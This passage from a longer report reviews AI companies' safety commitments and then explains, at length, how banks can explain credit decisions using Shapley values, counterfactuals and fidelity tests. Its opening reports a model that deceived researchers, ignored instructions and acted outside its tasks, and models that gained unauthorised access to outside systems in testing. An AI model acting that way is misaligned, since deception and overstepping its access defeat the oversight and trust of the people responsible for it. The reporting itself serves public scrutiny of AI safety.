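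Such evidence can quickly become outdated, as happened with the next version. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. Less than a month later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cited the Wall Street Journal in reporting that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

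This is the clearest case that summer of a company stopping a product. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to work much better without human help. The loss was bearable because the company had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more models the week before, so customers already had something new. The reported problems concerned the model's behaviour, so the definition of Critical cannot have been the reason for stopping it. OpenAI chose the standard and measured the model against it, and an outsider cannot say how close the model came to meeting it, or whether a model that brought in more money would have faced the same standard.

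### Anthropic's two promises

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. This promise was more demanding than OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version kept a much narrower promise, to delay development if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

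Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in Time magazine. He argued that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors rushed ahead, nobody would be safer, and the least careful companies would set the pace. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and still made the promise. By 2026, Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the promise because the models were far more valuable, competition was fiercer, and governments had not imposed common rules that would have limited a company's losses from pausing.

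OpenAI paused important training for two weeks and stayed among the leaders, which is some evidence against the idea that a company cannot stop alone without falling behind. But two weeks is short, and Anthropic's old policy could have required it to wait until the safety problem was solved.

The revision mattered later that year. On 14 August, a few days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a bit of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection.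 Anthropic may have been right that it could safely continue. But under the old promise an outsider could have argued that it had to stop because its safeguards had fallen behind, while the new promise also depends on whether Anthropic thinks it is ahead of everyone else.

Anthropic kept a different promise the same week it revised this one. Its terms barred the US military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon, which had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it did not intend to do either of these things, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

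Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

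The refusal was narrow, since Anthropic was willing to do most other military work, and it may have won the company some customers and recruits. But the possible losses went well beyond one contract, and they were clear before the deadline because the Pentagon had already threatened the penalties. Of the promises discussed here that a company demonstrably kept, this one carried the greatest possible losses.

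### The promises side by side

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2018): no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Military contracts | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | Dropped |
| OpenAI (2023): stronger safeguards for models that reach a dangerous threshold | Delays and computing power | Slowed Astra and released it with extra safeguards | Kept, by its own assessment |
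| OpenAI: outside safety monitors inside the company | Sharing sensitive information | Brought in METR, then dismissed three researchers, one of them reportedly over contacts with METR | Disputed |
| Anthropic (2023): pause training if safety measures fall behind | Losing ground to competitors | Replaced it with a narrower promise in February 2026 | Revised, and weakened |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | A contract and government penalties | Refused the Pentagon's demand | Kept |

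The five questions for judging a promise explain only some of these results. Every promise in the table names an act, at least roughly, and keeping each one required the company to give something up. The promises differed less in their wording than in what happened when the companies wanted to change them. Google and Anthropic each withdrew a promise by publishing a new document. They did so openly and took some criticism, but neither had to pay anyone or get anyone's consent.

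Outside checks were also mostly weak, because journalists cannot easily inspect a classified contract or rerun OpenAI's tests. The exception was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a customer that wanted exactly what Anthropic had promised to withhold. A promise to refuse something is easiest to check when the other side complains, so everyone could see whether Anthropic gave in.

The results also suggest that companies can't be sorted simply into sincere and insincere ones. Within a few days, Anthropic weakened one promise and kept another despite serious consequences. This may be because the consequences of keeping each promise were different in kind. Turning down a customer, even a very powerful one, left Anthropic free to go on building better models, whereas a long pause would have threatened its place in the industry. If so, promises about particular uses deserve more confidence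 than promises to stop development.

Companies kept two in five of the costly promises in the table, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often they keep such promises, because the cases come from news coverage, which is a biased selection. Suppose companies face 100 costly promises in a year, keep 90 and break 10. If reporters write about all ten broken promises but only five of the kept ones, readers will see 15 cases and think companies break two thirds of their promises, when they break a tenth. The bias can also run the other way, because companies will announce that they held back a model for safety but not that they skipped a review.

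The cases are not independent either. They all come from three companies, and both of OpenAI's rows stem from the same break-in. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose the cases before knowing the results. For example, they could take every conditional promise that a fixed group of companies published in one year, record every time a promise's condition was met, including times nobody reported, and find out what the company did.

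## Choosing and producing an explanation of a decision

Outsiders can check a bank's promise to explain its decisions more easily than a promise about weapons or dangerous models, because every refused applicant receives some of the evidence. Applicants know what they earn and owe, so they can tell whether the bank used the right figures.

### From reasons to responsibility

Supporters of explainability argue that it gives responsible AI some substance. If a bank tells an applicant why it refused her, she or an engineer may spot a mistake in the reasons. She can then contest the decision, which would be hard to do without the reasons. An investigator can find out who caused the mistake, and whoever caused it has a motive to prevent the next one.

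Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, treat explainability as the foundation of six other principles, where others list it as one among several: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. They conclude that responsible AI could not exist without it. In their fairness example, if an explanation shows that an applicant's gender contributed most to the refusal of a home loan, the bank has found a bias that it must correct. For accountability, they describe a self-driving car that changes lanes to avoid one vehicle and hits another. Knowing why the car changed lanes helps a court decide who was at fault.

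Explanations do help in both examples, but every step from a reason to a remedy also needs something else.

| Step | What an explanation adds | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find wrong data | The facts the model used, such as debts of €14,000 | Proof of the true figure |
| Find discrimination | Signs that gender, or something closely related to it, counted | Refusal rates for men and women, and a choice of fairness measure |
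| Contest the decision | Grounds for a complaint | An official with the power to reverse the decision |
| Assign blame | The part of the system that led to the result | Records of who approved it, and rules on who is liable |
| Prevent a repeat | A place for engineers to start | Someone who can make the bank change its model |

The gender example works only if the model receives the applicant's gender. If a bank deletes gender from its data, the model may still use part-time work, which is more common among women in many countries, and the explanation will then mention part-time work instead of gender. To find the bias, somebody has to compare how often the bank refuses men and women, which doesn't require explaining any decision. Engineers can also test robustness without explanations, by changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the score changes sharply.

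Explanations help people find the cause of a problem once a test has revealed it. But explainability is not literally the foundation of fairness or robustness, since people can measure both without it. It can even work against privacy. Baker and Xiang cite studies in which certain explanations of image models slightly improved an attacker's chances of reconstructing training images or copying the model.

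People can also understand a decision and still get no remedy. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes students in England who learned that a simple algorithm had set their grades using their schools' past results, a method that favoured rich schools. They were outraged, but they had to protest in the streets to put pressure on anyone.

Explanations can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study for Mozilla, pass on a warning that people may hold patients responsible for a medical decision because an explanation makes the patients seem to have had control over it. Similarly, if a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €9,000 less debt, the refusal may look like her fault even if the bank's rule was unreasonable.

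### Who is asking, and what they want to know

People who deal with a credit model ask different questions about it. An engineer may wonder why it gives self-employed people such low scores. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule a refusal needs to know which facts the model left out. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her details right and what she could change. A regulator asks whether the bank treats whole groups of people lawfully, which no explanation of a single decision can settle. A chart of 40 weighted factors might suit the engineer but be useless to the applicant.

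Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, recommend that before choosing a method, an organisation should identify who will read the explanation, ask those people what they would need to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and find out what they will do with the explanation. Someone who reads it once needs less than someone whose comments will change the model. Researchers have often skipped these steps. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, found that researchers had developed most methods on standard test data, with generic goals and no particular user in mind. A bank could avoid that mistake by talking to a few dozen refused applicants before it buys any software.

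In practice, explanations have mostly served engineers. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and list eight systems whose owners used explanations. Engineers read the explanations in five of these, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. None of the eight provided explanations to the people affected by the models' decisions. One firm that helped lenders explain their credit models calculated how much each fact contributed to a score. Risk analysts reviewed these figures before launch, loan officers could look at them, and support staff could use them to answer questions. The firm hoped to show them to applicants eventually, but had not yet done so.

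The engineers used explanations to find out what their models relied on. At one company, they discovered that a model trained to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The organisations also had reasons not to show explanations to the public. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, some took too long to compute, and some might have revealed private data.

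Brookings reached the same conclusion, but largely from these interviews, so it adds little independent evidence. Mozilla's study adds more. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed another seven, all with experience of making AI transparent. The participants worked on transparency mainly to find faults and improve accuracy, and legal compliance and audits were among the least common reasons they gave. Only 19 answered whether they trusted their tools' explanations, and none trusted them fully. Since the researchers sought out people who worked on transparency, other engineers probably paid even less attention to the public.

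These studies are now at least three years old, and newer evidence covers only one industry. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the software that recommends articles. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose, though three had internal dashboards that staff could use to show editors what the software was doing. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. But a bad article recommendation wastes a minute or two of a reader's time, whereas a refused loan can leave someone without a home, so news readers' lack of interest is weak evidence of what loan applicants want.

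A company can therefore truthfully report that it uses explainable AI although nobody outside its engineering department has ever received an explanation.

### A readable model or a separate explanation

A bank can take its reasons from an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, or keep a complex model and produce post hoc explanations with a separate method.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using interpretable models in decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree. A separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, it could replace the model. An interpretable model also makes it easier to account for facts it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested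 again, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider the seriousness themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out.

Complicated models also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 percent of the entries wrong, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

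Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. It has only three rules, and predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if he is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see in seconds which rule applied to him and whether the court has his age and record right. He can also see that being a young man is enough for a prediction of arrest, which many people would call unfair. Using an interpretable model makes such a rule easy to challenge but doesn't justify it.

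The case for post hoc explanation is mostly practical. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that organisations need to explain systems they already use, and that a decision may depend on several models. A lender might weigh the risk of default against the profit it expects, and accept a risky applicant who will pay a high interest rate. Making the default model readable would not fully explain that decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that a court may need an explanation of a model that was not designed to be explained. It also repeats a warning that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. For example, a scorecard is not readable in practice if it has 300 lines or an entry such as "behaviour index: 7".

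The main dispute is whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, expressed the common view that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often so complex that even experts struggle to interpret them. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", especially for tables of meaningful facts, such as data from loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data.

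*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison in favor of simple models, which often achieved more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. A bank might still prefer a complex model, because losing even 5 percent of its predictive power could mean more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid.

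Newer interpretable models come closer:

- *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a modified version of a large model for tables. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and users can see the weights. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88 percent, within 0.2 percent of the original's. But a loan officer who saw which past borrowers had counted would still not know why the network had treated them as similar to the applicant.
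- *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that did as well as the standard complex models on two datasets and slightly worse than the best of them on a third.

The choice of interpretable model matters as well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, the best were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. A bank that tries one traditional decision tree and gives up has not properly tested whether it needs a complex model. In the same comparison, models designed to have very few parts took much longer to train.

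These results suggest that an interpretable model for loan decisions would usually lose little accuracy and sometimes none, though nobody can be sure without trying one on the bank's own data. Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations try. The stricter would ban a black box, a model that people cannot understand or inspect, from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the stricter rule in which the organisation must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Such proof is close to impossible, since someone might later find a better model. The weaker rule seems more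 workable because it requires only a measurement.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computing, time and expertise to build. They are also harder to sell, because a company can hardly charge per use for three rules that anyone can copy. A bank may therefore use a complex model for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and its applicants will still need explanations.

### Dividing up the score

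Suppose a bank uses a complex model to score loan applicants and approves those who score at least 40. One applicant, who earns €1,800 a month and owes €14,000, scores 20. The bank compares her with a reference applicant who earns €2,600 a month and owes €5,000 but is otherwise the same, and who scores 50. The bank also runs the model on two mixed cases. The score is 40 with her income and the reference applicant's debts, and 45 with her debts and the reference applicant's income.

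A feature attribution divides the 30-point gap between income and debt. This is hard because the effect of each depends on the other. Low income takes away 10 points when debts are modest (from 50 to 40) but 25 when they are high (from 45 to 20). Someone who changes income first and debt second will therefore attribute 10 points to income and 20 to debt, while the opposite order gives 25 to income and 5 to debt.

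In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to share the winnings of a game among players who cooperate, and it amounts to averaging over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP, now a standard tool for explaining predictions, on this idea. With the formula as *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives it, the share of fact *i* is

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

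Here *n* is the number of facts, and the sum covers every set *S* of facts that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The number of facts in *S* is *s*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. The factorials give each set the proportion of orders in which exactly those facts come before *i*. With two facts, each weight is ½:

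- Income: ½ × (40 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 45) = −17.5
- Debt: ½ × (45 − 50) + ½ × (20 − 40) = −12.5

The shares add up to −30, so they account for the whole gap. Two facts require only four scores, but the number doubles with each additional fact. With 20 facts the bank would need more than a million scores for one applicant, so SHAP and similar tools estimate the shares from a sample.

People often justify Shapley values as the only method that satisfies a certain set of reasonable rules. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the many ways to apply the method to a model give very different results. Some even attribute part of the model's output to a fact that the model never uses. The choice of reference alone can change the explanation completely, as the table shows for the same applicant and model.

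| Reference | Its score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €2,600, owes €5,000 | 50 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Earns €1,800, owes €5,000 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| Earns €2,600, owes €14,000 | 45 | −25 | 0 |
| Average of all four combinations, equally common | 38.75 | −10.625 | −8.125 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. A bank that did not want to discuss income could compare her with other low earners. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average as a reference because choosing a single one can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common practice of setting every fact to zero, which can give strange results. For a loan, it would mean comparing her with someone aged zero. The shares mean little unless the bank also discloses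 its reference.

### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a loan applicant to be approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refused someone a loan because their income was £30,000, but would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the model works internally.

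To find counterfactuals for the applicant who scored 20, the bank changes her income, her debts or both to the reference applicant's figures and runs the model again. The last two columns show the outcomes if the bank required a higher score.

| Change | New score | Bank requires 40 | Bank requires 43 | Bank requires 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Debts only | 40 | Approved | Refused | Refused |
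| Income only | 45 | Approved | Approved | Refused |
| Both | 50 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

At the actual requirement of 40, changing either one is enough. She could not have worked this out from the Shapley values, which would probably have misled her. She needs 20 more points, but income's share is only 17.5 and debt's is 12.5, so she might think she has to fix both. In fact, she would gain 25 points by fixing her income or 20 by fixing her debts. Low income alone costs 10 points and high debt alone costs 5, but the combination costs another 15. The Shapley method splits those 15 points equally between the two, whereas fixing either one gets all 15 back.

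The Shapley values also stay the same when the bank changes its requirement, even though the advice to the applicant changes. This is why Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish explaining a score from explaining a decision. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of facts that would change the decision if they were different, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. At a requirement of 40, income alone is one such set and debt alone is another. The two together do not qualify, because changing either would be enough. At 48, only the two together qualify.

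Counterfactuals can also leave out important reasons for a decision. If the bank tells her only that lower debts would have got her the loan, she will not learn that her income counted against her even more. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, connect this omission with two ways of respecting a person. One is to tell her what the bank held against her, so that she can judge whether it treated her properly, and the other is to tell her what to do next. Shapley values can help with the first and counterfactuals with the second, but neither shows whether it was fair to count income so heavily.

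Many methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but "smallest" has no obvious meaning when one change is €650 more a month and the other is €9,000 less debt. The bank would have to decide how much extra income counts as equal to a given reduction in debt. Rudin objects that the easiest change differs from person to person, and the bank usually does not know which it is. An applicant with help from family might repay the debt within a week, while another could more easily work longer hours. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which largely meets this objection because the applicant can choose.

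### What to write to the applicant

A change that would improve an applicant's score in the model may not do so in practice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who needs a higher income and takes a better-paid job. If the model also counts how long people have been with their employer, the applicant may lose as many points for changing jobs as they gain from the higher income. Waiting for a raise would instead increase both income and time in the job. The advice can also become outdated if the bank replaces its model before the applicant has saved enough to follow it.

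The bank's own interests may influence which advice it gives. Barocas and colleagues warn that choosing which facts to mention gives a company power it can use for its own benefit. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) considers advertisements based on explanations. In its example, a rejected job applicant is advised to learn the programming language Python, which would make her an attractive customer for anyone selling Python courses. Similarly, a bank might recommend reducing debts because it sells debt consolidation. It has less room to do this if it must list every change that would have reversed its decision.

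Before writing, the bank should also look for smaller changes. An income of €2,600 would bring the score to 45, which is more than she needs. Suppose the bank tries the incomes in between and finds that €2,450 is enough. It should test higher incomes as well before it writes "at least €2,450", because a complex model may not always give a higher score for a higher income. The bank could then send this notice:

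> We refused your loan because your application scored 20 points in our model and we require 40. The main reasons were your income of €1,800 a month, which counted most, and your debts of €14,000. With everything else the same, we would have approved the loan if your income had been at least €2,450 a month or your debts had been €5,000. If you change jobs to earn more, your score may fall at first, because it also depends on how long you have worked for your employer. We will accept a new application on these terms for the next 12 months, even if we change our model. If any of these figures is wrong, or if our model lacked relevant information, you can call Anna Berg in our loans department, who can reverse this decision.

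The notice leaves out the Shapley values, although the bank used them to rank the reasons and its engineers may want to see them. It includes the figures the bank used because a wrong figure is the easiest mistake for the applicant to prove. Under the 12-month guarantee, the bank may have to honour terms that its next model would reject, but without it the applicant could spend a year repaying debts and then fail a different test.

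*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports a test on credit data in which 22.2 percent of refused applicants could have done nothing to change the model's prediction, so any list of factors to work on would have misled them. A bank should tell these applicants that nothing within their control would have changed the result, so that they can try another lender.

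## Checking that an explanation is accurate and useful

The audit in the bank's rewritten promise tests only the change that each letter states, so a letter can pass even if its "main reasons" are wrong or nobody can use it. Because explanations can also be window-dressing, a bank that sends them should check that the reasons match the model and help the people who read them.

### Comparing the reasons with the model

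Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can sound sensible even when its fidelity is very low. If a lending model rejects applicants mainly because of their postcode, a letter that gives low income as the reason will still convince most readers, because they expect lenders to care about income.

The simplest fidelity test uses a model whose reasons the testers already know. A bank can run its explanation software on an old scorecard that gives 20 points for a steady job and check whether the software reports those points. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that testers rarely know the true reasons behind the complex models that need explaining. Software that passes the scorecard test may still explain a neural network inaccurately.

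Testers can also check an explanation by changing an applicant's details and rerunning the model. For the applicant who scored 20, the bank calculated that low income had lowered her score by 17.5 points and high debts by 12.5. If income counted more, giving her the reference applicant's income should raise her score more than giving her the reference applicant's debts. It does, because her score rises to 45 with the new income and to 40 with the new debts. Some changes produce people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's score for such a person means little, so testers should use plausible combinations.

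In a method called Remove and Retrain, testers train the model again without the facts ranked most important in the explanations. If the new model predicts defaults just as well, the explanations may be wrong. But the new model may also do well because a remaining fact carries much the same information as a deleted one, as rent might for income. The test requires the training data, which outside auditors often lack, and it evaluates a new model instead of the one used to refuse the applicant.

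### Scrambling the model

If an explanation stays the same when the model changes completely, it cannot be explaining the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in two tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to classify it as, say, a bird.

One test destroys what the network has learned by replacing its weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. The researchers made a new map after each step. Simple gradient maps, which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, changed substantially, and so did GradCAM maps. But maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomized.

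The other test shuffles the labels before training, so a picture of a bird might be labelled "truck". The researchers trained each network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than guessing on new pictures. A useful method should give very different maps for this network and one trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the model was trained on random diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

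The maps that failed looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using any model. To a viewer, a neat outline of a bird suggests that the network recognised the bird. Another method, integrated gradients, was harder to judge by eye. Its maps still showed the bird after the researchers scrambled several of the network's layers, but the parts that counted for and against the answer were unrelated to those in the original map.

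*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the pictures used. It reports that Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is useless for every task, and passing proves even less, since a method that turned the weights into random noise would also pass. Researchers still use the test to reject bad methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret.

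A bank can do the same with its credit model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two ways to do it: drawing new random weights or shuffling the learned ones. The bank would then explain the same 500 refusals again. If most letters still gave low income as the main reason, the software would be describing what lenders usually care about, not what this model does. Decision trees have no weights of this kind, so a bank that uses them would shuffle the records of who repaid and retrain the model.

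The problem also arises with data other than pictures. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of the same kind, one that classified breast tumours with 96 percent accuracy and one trained on random labels. In this example, the SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

### Methods that disagree

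Explanation methods whose output does depend on the model can still give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

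The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One gave 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants, and another gave seven facts about each of a set of defendants scored by COMPAS. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, perhaps because 20 facts can be ranked in many more ways than seven. Even for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. In 86 percent of the responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either chose between conflicting methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite, or did not know what to do.

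Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference. LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the scores. Her debts might lower her score considerably compared with someone who owes €5,000, while a few hundred euros more or less would hardly change it. SHAP would then rate debt as important and LIME would not.

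Newer studies show the same pattern in credit scoring. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important facts, but their agreement on the order was so weak that it could have been due to chance. Owning a home, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh for SHAP.

An explanation can also depend on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of them, SHAP ranked the facts substantially differently, with a correlation below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the gap was largest between types, such as decision trees and linear models. SHAP may still have been accurate, because two models can reach the same answer in different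 ways. A linear model deducts the same number of points for low income whatever the applicant's debts, while a tree can penalise the combination of low income and high debts. But a refused applicant might have received different reasons if the bank had picked another model that also refused her.

Even the way a bank records its data can change the shares SHAP assigns to each fact. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the classifier fixed but recorded one number in bands, like the income brackets on a form. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 percent of cases. Yet in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the conditions, SHAP's shares changed a lot while the class stayed the same. The rankings barely changed, and the top three facts stayed the same. A bank should therefore hesitate to write that income accounted for "58 percent"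 of a refusal, even if it is confident that income counted most.

Agreement between explanation methods can be useful evidence, and *XALIGN* (2026) treats it that way in a study of credit data. The methods agreed about the effects of low savings, having no checking account, and the length and size of the loan, but not about age. Two found that being middle-aged or older had a negative effect, and the third found hardly any effect. A bank could cite the factors the methods agreed on with some confidence and investigate age further.

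But methods may agree because they share the same assumptions, as two versions of SHAP do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also shows that developers can train a model so that its explanations agree. This may make the model easier to explain, but that agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate.

### The same refusal with a different main reason

Thackshanaramana explains that in a linear model, a fact's SHAP share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose a model deducts one point for every €1,000 of debt. If the average applicant owes €6,000, the SHAP share for the debt of the woman who owes €14,000 is a loss of 8 points. If the average rises to €10,000, that share falls to a loss of 4 points, though neither she nor the model has changed.

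In the bank's more complex model, changing the reference applicant can reverse the order of the reasons. Suppose the new reference applicant still earns €2,600 but owes nothing.

| | Reference owes €5,000 | Reference owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 50 | 80 |
| Score with her income and the reference debts | 40 | 70 |
| Score with the reference income and her debts | 45 | 45 |
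| Her own score | 20 | 20 |
| Income's share | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Debt's share | −12.5 | −42.5 |
| Main reason | Income | Debt |

With the new reference, debt's share is ½ × (45 − 80) + ½ × (20 − 70) = −42.5. Income's share stays the same because low income still takes off 10 points when debts are low and 25 when they are high. So the bank could give either her income or her debts as the main reason for the refusal, depending on which reference it used.

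Both letters pass the fidelity tests, so the tests do not settle which one is better. In each column, the shares add up to the whole gap between her score and the reference. Rerunning the model also confirms each ranking. Correcting her income helps more with the old reference (45 compared with 40), and correcting her debts helps more with the new one (70 compared with 45).

The second half of the bank's letter does not have this problem, because the model would approve her with an income of €2,450 or debts of €5,000 whichever reference the bank uses to rank the reasons. The bank can make the first half almost as definite by naming the reference, for example by writing "compared with an applicant who earns €2,600 and owes €5,000, your income counted most".

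### When the bank and the applicant want different things

People can also make explanations that deliberately mislead. But Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of complex models are unreliable even without deception when the explainer and the reader have conflicting interests. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers who are fixing their own model want the most informative explanation they can get.
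2. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.
3. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision. The explanation depends on the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, and for each of these there are several reasonable choices.
4. The bank makes those choices, so it can pick the explanation that suits it, and an outsider cannot prove that another one is correct.
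5. An examiner who is allowed to run the model does better to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how often the model refuses men and women. An examiner who may not run the model cannot check the explanations anyway.

The evidence for the third step is strong. Bordt and colleagues compared methods and also looked for counterfactual explanations in the German loan data, where they found more than 100 for each person. When they switched from one common type of model to another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that had worked for a typical applicant still worked.

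The last step of the argument is convincing for regulators but not for applicants. An applicant cannot run the model, and she cannot learn from statistics about men and women that the bank recorded her debts as €14,000 when she owes €4,000. A counterfactual can also be useful to her even if it is not the only one. If the letter promises approval at debts of €5,000, whether that is true does not depend on what other changes would also have worked.

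The fourth step depends on the bank choosing its explanation after it knows the case. If the consumer association fixed the method and reference a year in advance, the bank could no longer pick convenient ones for each applicant. The association might choose badly, but it would not share the bank's interest in avoiding complaints. Bordt and colleagues also expect that much of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, though they knew of no research that had tested such models where interests conflict.

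### How rarely researchers ask people

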